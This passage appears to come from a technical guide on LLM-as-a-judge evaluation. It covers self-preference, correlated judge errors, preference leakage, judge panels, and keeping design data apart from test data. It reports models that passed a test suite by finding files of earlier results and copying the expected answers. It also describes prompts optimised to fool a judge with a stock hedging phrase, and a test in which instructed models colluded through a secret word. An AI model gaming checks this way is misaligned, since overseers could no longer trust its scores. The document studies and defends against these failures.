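Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own" or from "another language model". The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, and the selection's true source hardly mattered. With research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores. Developers should therefore avoid telling the judge that it wrote the replies, which happens in some loops where a model improves its own work.

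Removing labels won't remove the whole bias, though. On the same 200 questions, naming the models slightly reduced the average bias of Ansari and colleagues' judges, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This contrasts with Chae and colleagues' result, possibly because a judge connects a product name with itself less readily than it does the words "your own". Removing the rubric didn't help either, as the bias was 1.26 places when the judges ranked 100 sets of answers on overall quality alone.

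Changing how the judge compares answers may help more. Yang and colleagues had each of four biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria became that judge's verdict. The judges' bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of this came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

### When does the bias cancel during revision?

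Self-preference need not mislead a developer who is only choosing between drafts of a specification. If the same model serves as both policy model and judge, and it adds 5 points to every draft's score, the ranking of the drafts doesn't change. A constant bonus also cancels when the judge compares replies from two drafts side by side, because the same model wrote both replies.

Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that the bonus often takes the form of extra false passes, so it shrinks as drafts improve and produce fewer bad replies. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of other models' bad replies, but 35% of its own bad ones. One draft gives good replies 60% of the time and another 70%. The judge would pass 65% and 72.5% of the replies if another model wrote them, but 71% and 77% if it wrote them itself. The better draft still scores higher, but by 6 points instead of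 7.5. If the judge passed nearly all of its own replies, there would be almost no difference to detect.

A constant bonus does matter if the shop has an absolute pass mark or is choosing between policy models. Suppose the bonus is 5 points. With a pass mark of 75%, a draft whose true pass rate is 70% would pass. If the judge's own model has a true pass rate of 72% and a competitor's has 75%, the judge's model would score 2 points higher despite being worse. A bonus for outputs from the judge's wider model family would distort the choice between models in the same way.

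The bonus can also change from draft to draft. Suppose the shop's prompt asks for short, plain replies, and the judge gives these a bonus of only 1 point because they don't resemble its usual writing. Deleting that instruction restores the model's normal style and the full 5-point bonus, so the score rises by 4 points even if the replies are no better, and the developer keeps the edit. Using a different policy model may not prevent this. If Wataoka and colleagues are right that judges overrate familiar text whoever wrote it, an edit that makes another model write more like the judge could gain the same kind of bonus.

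None of these studies revised a specification and measured whether the judge's bias grew as the replies became more familiar to it. The rewriting experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest. In it, a change of style altered the bias by more than 11 points for one small model but by only about 2 for a larger one, and the rewriting was not aimed at raising any model's score.

The law-exam study weakly suggests that the effect isn't always large. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers during optimisation, the resulting prompt gained only 0.7 points more under Qwen than under DeepSeek. When Qwen judged gpt-oss-120b's answers instead, the difference was 2.6 points. If revision had mainly increased Qwen's preference for its own writing, one would expect the first difference to be larger. But these are single runs, and Elganayni and colleagues did not measure familiarity.

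A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities could check for this bias by calculating the perplexity of each draft's replies under the judge. If a new draft scores higher and its replies have much lower perplexity than the previous draft's, the developer has a reason to read them before accepting the gain. Good replies may also have low perplexity, so a fall in perplexity alone doesn't show the gain is false.

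## Is a judge from another developer independent?

A developer worried about self-preference can use another company's model as the judge. The policy model then no longer grades its own replies, but the new judge may make the same mistakes as the old one. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, sometimes on text a competitor's model wrote, and use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Some replies are also hard for any model to judge. If the kitchen-appliance shop brings in another company's model and both judges mistake "I may be mistaken, but" for an honest admission of doubt, the new judge will confirm the old one's error.

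### When two judges make the same mistake

To compare two judges, a developer can mark each judge's verdicts 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The error correlation, ρ, is the standard correlation between the two resulting lists. It is 0 if the judges err together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same outputs.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both judges accept something false. If p₁ and p₂ are the judges' false-pass rates on bad outputs, then:

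Share of bad outputs that both pass = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the design judge and a held-out judge each pass 10% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad outputs pass both judges, so the held-out judge catches 90% of the design judge's false passes. If their errors correlate at 0.25, 3.25% pass both (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09), and the held-out judge catches 67.5%. At a correlation of 1, it catches none.

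These rates are averages over ordinary bad outputs. If revision has left most of the shop's false passes relying on one stock phrase, a held-out judge will probably catch nearly all of them or hardly any, depending on whether the phrase also leads it to pass bad outputs. A low average correlation makes a shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

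Error correlation treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't show whether two models chose the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that can, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. For one question, it is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over the options, where p₁ and p₂ are here the probabilities the two models give an option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For questions with m options, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities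 the models give the right option.

For example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on ten. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of those ten, their observed agreement is 0.79 and CAPA is 0.39. If they choose different wrong options on all ten, their observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is 0.13. The error correlation is 0.375 in both cases. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so CAPA adds less information when comparing judges that give such verdicts.

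Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models was 0.84 on average.

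Much of that correlation could be legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. It was at least 0.60 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and at most 0.45 for the four larger ones. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger judges, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

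A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to accept wrong answers it would also have given. A judge that can check replies against the shop's fact sheet should make this mistake less often. The study also can't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the written answers were.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. If this trend continues, replacing two judges with stronger ones from different companies may reduce errors overall, but the new judges may share more of the errors that remain.

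### How much does a different family help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33% agreement, though this baseline is low because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

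Sharing a developer raised this rate by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and by 6.6 on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. The rate was also about 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So on Helm, two strong models from different companies shared more of their wrong answers than two average models from the same company.

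Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families prevents shared mistakes. Fifteen open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, each classified claims as true or false. To compare families, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of from its written answer.

| Kind of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
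|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. This rate stayed high partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. But even without those two families, pairing across families lowered the rate by only about one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

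The formula for joint false passes helps explain this. For two judges that each pass 10% of bad outputs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint false passes from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a held-out judge that passes only 5% of bad outputs reduces them to 2.9%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be the better check. The measurements come from probes and fixed true-or-false claims, so correlations between written verdicts on a policy model's replies may differ.

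A judge's grades can still depend heavily on whether it belongs to the same family as the model it is grading. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's false-pass rate on code from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, was about 12 times its average rate on code from unrelated models, though subtler mistakes in GPT-oss-120B's code may explain part of the difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges comparing pairs of replies favoured their own family in all four families it tested. Much of this preference was related to how likely the judge would have been to write the text, as the familiarity explanation of self-preference predicts.

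### Preference leakage

A judge may favour another company's model because that model learned from the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this by having three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers. Mistral 7B comes from a different developer than the teachers, and the researchers used the version without instruction training so that it would not already have learned from other assistants. Pairs of the trained copies then answered the questions in two benchmarks, and the teachers judged which answer was better.

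The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student, it is the win rate under its own teacher minus the average win rate under the two teachers, divided by that average. The score for a pair is the mean of the two students' results. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each pick their own student in 60% of comparisons. Each student then wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, for an average of 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

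The actual score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same when Li and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% respectively.

The score compares GPT-4o and Llama only with each other, so a score near zero could mean that both were impartial or that both favoured the same style. In either case, a developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama as a check on these students would have got much the same result, even though the judges came from different companies.

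Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
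| Same family, older series (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on company names to tell whether a judge is independent, because the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate Mistral model to a new student that had never trained on the judge's answers. The low score in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, since GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been less consistent in its style preferences.

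The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so their bias probably did not depend on recognising them. However, a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. At least some of the bias therefore seems to come from the style the student picked up in training.

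The effect was much smaller (5.2%) when Li and colleagues trained the students on the teachers' preferences between pairs of replies instead of on full answers. The effect disappeared (−2.7%) when they just put four of a teacher's answers into the prompt as examples. Including a few judge-written examples in a system prompt may therefore do little harm. But Li and colleagues didn't select the examples for their effect on the judge's score, as an optimiser would.

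### How many independent votes does a panel have?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. A panel works best if its members make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote a member that is wrong. Extra members add little if they tend to make the same mistakes.

A formula from survey statistics gives a panel's effective number of independent votes:

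Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Five judges whose errors are equally correlated at 0.25 have 5/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 2.5, effective votes. Adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.25, or four.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families on four tasks. In three tasks, the judges labelled how short texts relate to each other, and the majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer. In the fourth, the judges picked the better of two replies.

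| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which reply is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The two same-family pairs correlated at about 0.44. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

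Many MNLI items are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are reasonable minority readings that several judges may share. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The comparison with the best single judge is weaker evidence against panels than it looks, because a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel at least avoids relying entirely on one poor judge.

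Larger panels have not solved the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same three text tasks. By two other measures of how well a panel stands in for people, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people. Choosing judges by their measured errors worked better than adding more. Replacing at most two judges in a panel of the most accurate ones raised one measure of diversity by 25 to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

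Panels of judges can also reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families. This lowered the false-pass ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, which has simpler instructions, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so each time the panel wrongly passed GPT-5's code, at least two judges from other families had too. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore can't come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to notice, or the other judges may have liked its style. Pombal and colleagues also looked at tests that every model's code had failed, where any pass was wrong. The judges still agreed more often than chance would predict, so they tended to give false passes to the same outputs.

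### EigenBench's weighted consensus

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to models that the others rate highly, whereas an ordinary panel gives every judge an equal vote. The models answer a set of everyday questions, then compare one another's answers against a constitution, such as a list of criteria for kindness. They don't see the constitution when they answer, and they don't know which model wrote an answer when they judge it.

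From these comparisons, EigenBench calculates T_ij, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. Model j's final score is:

t_j = Σ t_i × T_ij

The sum runs over all judges, and each judge's weight, t_i, is its own final score. The method finds the set of scores that satisfies all these equations at once. Suppose model A gives 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to model B, while B gives 70% to A and 30% to itself. A's score is then about 0.64 and B's is about 0.36, so A's judgments count for more.

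Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgements of kindness with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. On average, a model's judgements differed from a person's about as much as two people's differed from each other. In another test, 15 models judged one another's answers to graduate-level science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking was close to the true one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77.

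A consensus of models can recover useful information without labels. But the weighting relies on the assumption that a model that follows the constitution well also judges it well, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait. The weighting also can't correct a preference that most of the models share. If they all mistake a stock phrase for honest doubt, models that use the phrase will score well and gain more weight as judges.

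Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by telling some models to use a secret word and to prefer answers that contained it. These models' scores rose quickly as their number grew, although the relative scores of the three honest models changed little. Models that learned the same stylistic preferences in training could raise one another's scores in a similar way without being told to.

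### Choosing a held-out judge

The most useful test of a possible held-out judge is how often it catches the design judge's false passes. Suppose that people at the shop label 200 bad replies, of which the design judge wrongly passes 40. They then try two other judges on the same replies (again, the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | False passes among all 200 | False passes among the design judge's 40 | Share of the 40 caught |
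|---|---|---|---|
| A, from another company | 20 | 16 | 60% |
| B, from the design judge's family | 24 | 8 | 80% |

B catches more of the errors that matter here, even though A comes from another company and makes fewer false passes overall. With only 40 replies, either percentage could easily be off by 12 to 15 points, so the shop should label more before relying on a small difference. It also needs labelled good replies, including honest admissions of uncertainty, because a judge that rejects everything would catch all 40.

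The bad replies should come from late drafts as well as early ones, since revision can make a rare kind of error common. The shop could also write some bad replies to test particular weaknesses, such as confident guesses that open with a polite phrase. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and evaluated model against known answers, so the shop should repeat the test if it changes its policy model.

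A judge's model family is still worth checking, especially for any relation to the policy model. The shop should avoid using the policy model itself, its close relatives or any model known to have written the policy model's training data. Companies often don't disclose where their training data came from, so a judge from another developer may not be independent. If two candidates do equally well on the labelled replies, the less closely related one is the safer choice.

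A developer with few labels can use a partial check proposed by Gorbett and colleagues. Each judge separately considers a claim and its opposite, such as "the reply tells the customer that the fact sheet leaves the question open" and "the reply does not tell the customer this". One of the two claims must be false, so if both judges accept both claims, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on written verdicts, the check caught 30 to 78% of shared errors after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It misses every case in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they might if the same phrase misled them both.

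## How should design data be kept apart from test data?

A held-out judge loses its value if the developer consults it while still editing, and unused prompts lose theirs in the same way. The developer of the kitchen-appliance shop's assistant used one judge and the same 50 questions for everything. Working in a fixed order would have kept a second judge and some questions in reserve:

1. Describe the intended behaviour in plain words, separately from the rubric, and set a pass mark. The shop might require a gain of at least 10 points under both judges, with no loss on questions that the fact sheet answers.
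2. Group the customer questions by scenario, then assign whole groups at random to a design set, a selection set and a test set.
3. Choose a design judge and a held-out judge, and fix each one's model version, instructions and rating scale.
4. Revise the specification using only the design judge's verdicts on the design set.
5. Score the best drafts on the selection set with the design judge, and choose one.
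6. Freeze the chosen draft, together with the policy model's version and settings.
7. Run the original draft and the frozen one on the test set, once, and have both judges score the replies. Have the held-out judge score both drafts' replies to the design questions too.
8. Report both judges' scores for both drafts, and how many drafts the developer tried.

A developer who sets the pass mark first can't choose one that the final draft happens to meet. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, committing to a hypothesis and a method before they collect data. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) point out that preregistration keeps the statistics valid but stops researchers from exploring their data for ideas. The order above avoids that restriction because the developer can explore the design set freely.

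Grouping by scenario matters because a narrow rule looks general when the test set contains near-copies of design cases. Suppose the design set has a question about washing the blender jug and the test set has one about washing the food processor's bowl. A rule to admit ignorance about dishwashers would pass both, but it wouldn't help a customer who asks whether the toaster works abroad.

The test includes the original draft because judges differ so much in strictness that gains over that draft are easier to compare across judges than scores are. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points in a classification task on which judges were 96.5% accurate on average. More detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 points. A revised draft that scores 96% with one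 judge and 70% with another may therefore have improved on the original by the same amount under both.

### An optimiser's validation set is not a test set

What GEPA and similar optimisers call a validation set is really a selection set, so the winning score on it includes some luck.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares gains on the tasks used to select a prompt with gains on separate test tasks. The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. LLM judges score whether each cited source is relevant and supports the claim, and a report with the wrong answer gets zero. The study used 24 tasks for design, 24 for selection and 500 for testing, and no two sets shared a source article. The prompt chosen by the optimizer, GEPA, raised the selection score by 0.202 but the test score by only 0.079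 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). In two further runs, the selection score rose by 0.290 and 0.147, and the test score by 0.130 and 0.112. Test scores therefore improved in all three runs, but the selection set overstated the gain by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6.

Nearly half of the first run's winning prompt was design questions copied out with their answers, but these can't explain the shortfall, because the selection questions came from other articles. The copied answers didn't seem to help on the design questions either, where the gain was 0.090. The small selection set is a better explanation. Judging by how much the gain varied between test tasks, an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, and GEPA chose among several candidates. In the law-exam study, Elganayni and colleagues used a much larger selection set of 240 questions, but they acknowledge that they still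 chose among prompts without measuring the uncertainty in the scores.

A developer who finds copied answers in a prompt should delete them before the test, because deleting even apparently useless text creates a new, untested draft. When Lumer and colleagues deleted copied answers, the average score on 100 test tasks fell from 0.767 to 0.731, though the difference may be due to chance.

The same study only weakly supports grouping questions by scenario. On 96 new questions about the design articles, the gain was 0.112, not much higher than the 0.079 on unrelated articles. Still, grouping takes almost no effort. Questions from one scenario also tend to pass or fail together, so the 500 test tasks, which came from 254 articles, hold less information than 500 unrelated tasks would. The interval around 0.079 is therefore probably slightly too narrow.

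### What does it cost to reuse a test set?

One test set can give trustworthy scores for many drafts if the developer writes all of them before seeing any of the scores. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, give the number of prompts this takes:

n = ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here T is the number of drafts, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable risk that any of the T scores is off by more than ε. For 20 drafts, 5-point accuracy and 95% confidence, n is ln(800)/0.005, or about 1,337. For a single frozen draft, n is 738. The formula is conservative, and the usual approximation for a single pass rate gives about 385.

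The formula stops working if each score influences the next draft, because later drafts then depend on which prompts happened to be in the test set. The simplest solution is to use a fresh set of 1,337 prompts for every round, or about 26,700 prompts for 20 rounds.

Limiting the feedback from the test set can reduce this number. If the developer receives one of m possible messages after each round, the first message can lead to at most m different second drafts, the next to at most m² third drafts, and so on. A test set large enough to score all these possible drafts accurately is also large enough for the ones the developer actually writes. Hubis and colleagues show that T rounds then need roughly this many prompts:

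n = [T ln m + ln(2m / ((m − 1)δ))] / (2ε²)

| Feedback after each of 20 rounds | Possible messages | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 3,650 |
| One of five grades | 5 | 7,220 |
| Pass rate in whole per cent | 101 | 19,200 |
| A very short written reason | 1,000,000 | 56,000 |

A five-word reason with 16 options for each word has about a million possible versions, and judges usually write more than five words about every reply. With feedback this varied, reusing one test set takes more prompts than using 20 fresh sets.

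These are worst-case figures, and reuse often does less harm. Image-recognition researchers reused the same test sets for years. When others built new ones, all the models scored lower on them, but the models that had done best on the old sets generally still did best.

Written reasons are also risky because they tell the editor what to change. In the design set, this makes them useful. When Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA only a total score, its prompts did slightly worse than the original on 120 unseen tasks (−0.021). With comments on each criterion, its prompts did better than the original (+0.075). Each figure is the average of only two runs.

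Whoever revises the draft should see the design judge's full comments on the design set, at most each draft's average score on the selection set, and nothing from the test set until the draft is frozen. A colleague who doesn't edit the specification can keep the test questions and the held-out judge's verdicts. Hubis and colleagues built software that encrypts the test set so that developers can't open it. After the agreed number of rounds, the software prompts developers for a new test set, and they may use the old one for design.

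Nakkiran and Błasiok explain why pass-or-fail feedback needs even fewer test prompts if the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier result must have been "fail", so the developer writes the same drafts as someone who assumed in advance that each one would fail. The 1,337 prompts are then enough for 20 drafts after all, and about 2,120 are enough for 1,000. But the developer learns only that the draft passed, and needs another unused set to estimate its pass rate.

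### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method called Thresholdout, which checks many results against a hidden holdout set while revealing little about it. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a draft, and the program calculates its average score on the design questions and on the hidden questions.
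2. The program compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the design average. The developer learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the hidden average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
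5. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering, and the developer needs a new hidden set.

Drafts that don't overfit use up little of the budget, so a moderately larger hidden set can check far more of them. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records with random features and coin-flip labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They built one from 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and it scored over 63% on the reused holdout set. When they accessed the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared.

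The formal guarantee requires more hidden questions than a developer could collect. With the constants in the proof, testing 20 drafts to within 5 points would take about 4.5 million, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings. But a developer with only a few hundred questions is better off testing once.

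Thresholdout also doesn't protect against the judge's errors. Suppose the design judge passes 96% of the replies to the design questions and 94% of the replies to the hidden ones, because it accepts "I may be mistaken, but" in both. The two scores are close, so Thresholdout returns 96%, even if only about 70% of the replies are good. It can only test whether a score would hold up on more questions of the same kind with the same judge. The formulas for the number of prompts have the same limitation. They limit the error from sampling questions, and using them means assuming that the judge's score is worth measuring.

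### When to retire a held-out judge

Suppose the shop's second judge, held out until now, rejects "I may be mistaken, but". The developer changes the phrase to "Our information may not cover this, but", which the second judge accepts even when an invented fact follows. The developer has now fitted the prompt to both judges, so the second is also a design judge and its next score is no more independent than the first's.

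The second judge can still help with design, because it catches some of the first judge's false passes. But the final test now needs a third judge, as well as new questions if the developer has read the replies to the old ones.

Limiting the held-out judge's feedback to pass or fail reveals less about its preferences, but the guarantee that Nakkiran and Błasiok describe for prompts doesn't extend to judges. Adding prompts makes a bad draft less likely to pass by luck, but a judge's blind spot affects every question of the relevant kind. If each draft that fools the design judge has an independent 10% chance of fooling the held-out judge, and the developer submits five such drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 41%, however many questions the test contains.

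Judges are also harder to replace than prompts. The shop can collect new customer questions every week, but only a few companies make strong models, and those models make many of the same errors. The developer should therefore save the held-out judge for drafts that are otherwise ready for release.

### A frozen split and canary cases

Wahi's contract-review system followed part of this procedure. It ran all the cases once, split them into design and held-out sets with the same proportion of passes and failures, and then kept the split fixed. The models that diagnosed failures and wrote edits were given only the design cases. The coordinating program read only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 design cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones.

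The system used only the design cases to decide which edits to keep. But it also checked the held-out pass rate after every round, and raised a warning if the design score had risen and the held-out score had not. If a developer rolls back an edit because of the warning, the held-out cases become part of the selection set. The leak is small because the developer learns little from a warning, but the final score should come from cases that were not used in these decisions.

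Most of the holdouts were too small to be useful. Apart from the 19-case set, they had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout at all. Suppose an edit gives each held-out case a 10% chance of changing from fail to pass and never makes a passing case fail. With five held-out cases, the held-out pass rate would not rise 59% of the time, which would be a false warning of overfitting if the design score had gone up. With 19 cases, this would happen 14% of the time. Wahi treats the small holdouts only as a check for gross failures.

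Wahi also plants a canary case in each suite, which a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an audit. The idea came from a mistake in a 47-case suite, where one case required the model to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some early runs passed all 47 cases because the models had found files containing earlier results and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, the same system passed only 68.1% of the cases.

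The shop could add a question whose rubric requires an invented reference number that isn't in the fact sheet, and exclude that question from the reported pass rate. If a reply passes, either the answer has leaked or the judge is ignoring the rubric. This test wouldn't detect the stock phrase, though, because an assistant that hedges and then guesses would fail the question just as an honest one would.

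### Choosing a constitution from a few questions

A small selection set can be enough to choose a specification, even if it is far too small to measure how good the specification is. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three medical-ethics constitutions with a plain prompt that had no ethical content. One constitution came from the American Medical Association's principles, one from World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, and one was a simple "first, do no harm" prompt. Ten open-weight models answered 400 clinical dilemmas under each prompt. The other nine models gave each answer scores from 0 to 2 for respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. The WHO constitution produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models but lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25.

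The researchers therefore propose choosing a constitution separately for each model. They would discard any constitution that lowers any of the four scores by more than 0.1 compared with the plain prompt, then pick the one that does best on what the developer considers most important. The shop's requirement that the assistant get no worse on questions the fact sheet answers has the same purpose.

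To find out how many dilemmas the rule needs, they compared its choices from small samples with its choices from all 400. When the overall score was the priority, 30 dilemmas led to the same choice 89% of the time, and the worst choice lost 0.018 points. Ten dilemmas led to the same choice 81% of the time, but the worst choice lost 0.099 points. With only four options, some of them far apart, a small sample was usually enough. Drafts from repeated revision may be much closer together, which makes the best one harder to identify but reduces the loss from a wrong choice.

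Yang and colleagues also tested the rule on three models not used to develop it, with two sets of questions. It chose the best constitution in all six cases, but this was almost guaranteed because the rule, as they describe it, uses the new model's own scores, and the same scores determine which constitution counts as best. The WHO constitution was best or tied for best in all six cases, so always choosing it would have worked equally well. A stronger test would choose the constitution using one set of dilemmas and measure it on another, with judges that had not influenced the choice.

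### What to conclude from the scores

In the shop's example, the design judge's score rose by 36 points on the design questions. Of these, 14 came from telling the model not to guess, 20 from the stock phrase and 2 from the sentence about the blender jug. If chance played no part, the score would rise by 34 points on new questions, because only the blender sentence would stop helping. A held-out judge that made no mistakes would give no credit for the stock phrase, so its score would rise by 16 points on the design questions and 14 on new ones.

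Many real results will be mixed like this. The table shows simpler cases that start from the same 36-point gain, again with invented numbers.

| Design judge, new questions | Held-out judge, design questions | Held-out judge, new questions | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +34 | +3 | +2 | The draft fits the design judge, or the held-out judge is too weak to detect the gain | Read the replies on which the judges disagree |
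| +3 | +34 | +2 | The draft fits the design questions, or was lucky on them | Remove narrow rules and test again on new questions |
| +34 | +33 | +32 | The assistant has improved, or the judges share a blind spot, or the rubric leaves something out | Have people read a sample of replies before release |
| +3 | +3 | +1 | The draft fits both the design judge and the design questions, or the first gain was noise in the judge's verdicts | Keep the original draft |

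The shop also needs to know how precise these gains are. If 20% of replies to 200 new questions change from fail to pass and 6% change from pass to fail, the gain is 14 points, give or take about 7. With only 50 questions, the margin would be about 14 points, so the shop could barely distinguish the gain from zero.

The first row is the hardest to interpret, because the new judge may be less accurate. Suppose it accepts 70% of good replies and 50% of bad ones. A true improvement of 10 points then raises the score by only 2, so the shop's real gain of 14 points would appear as about 3. Even with several hundred questions, it might be impossible to distinguish that from no gain.

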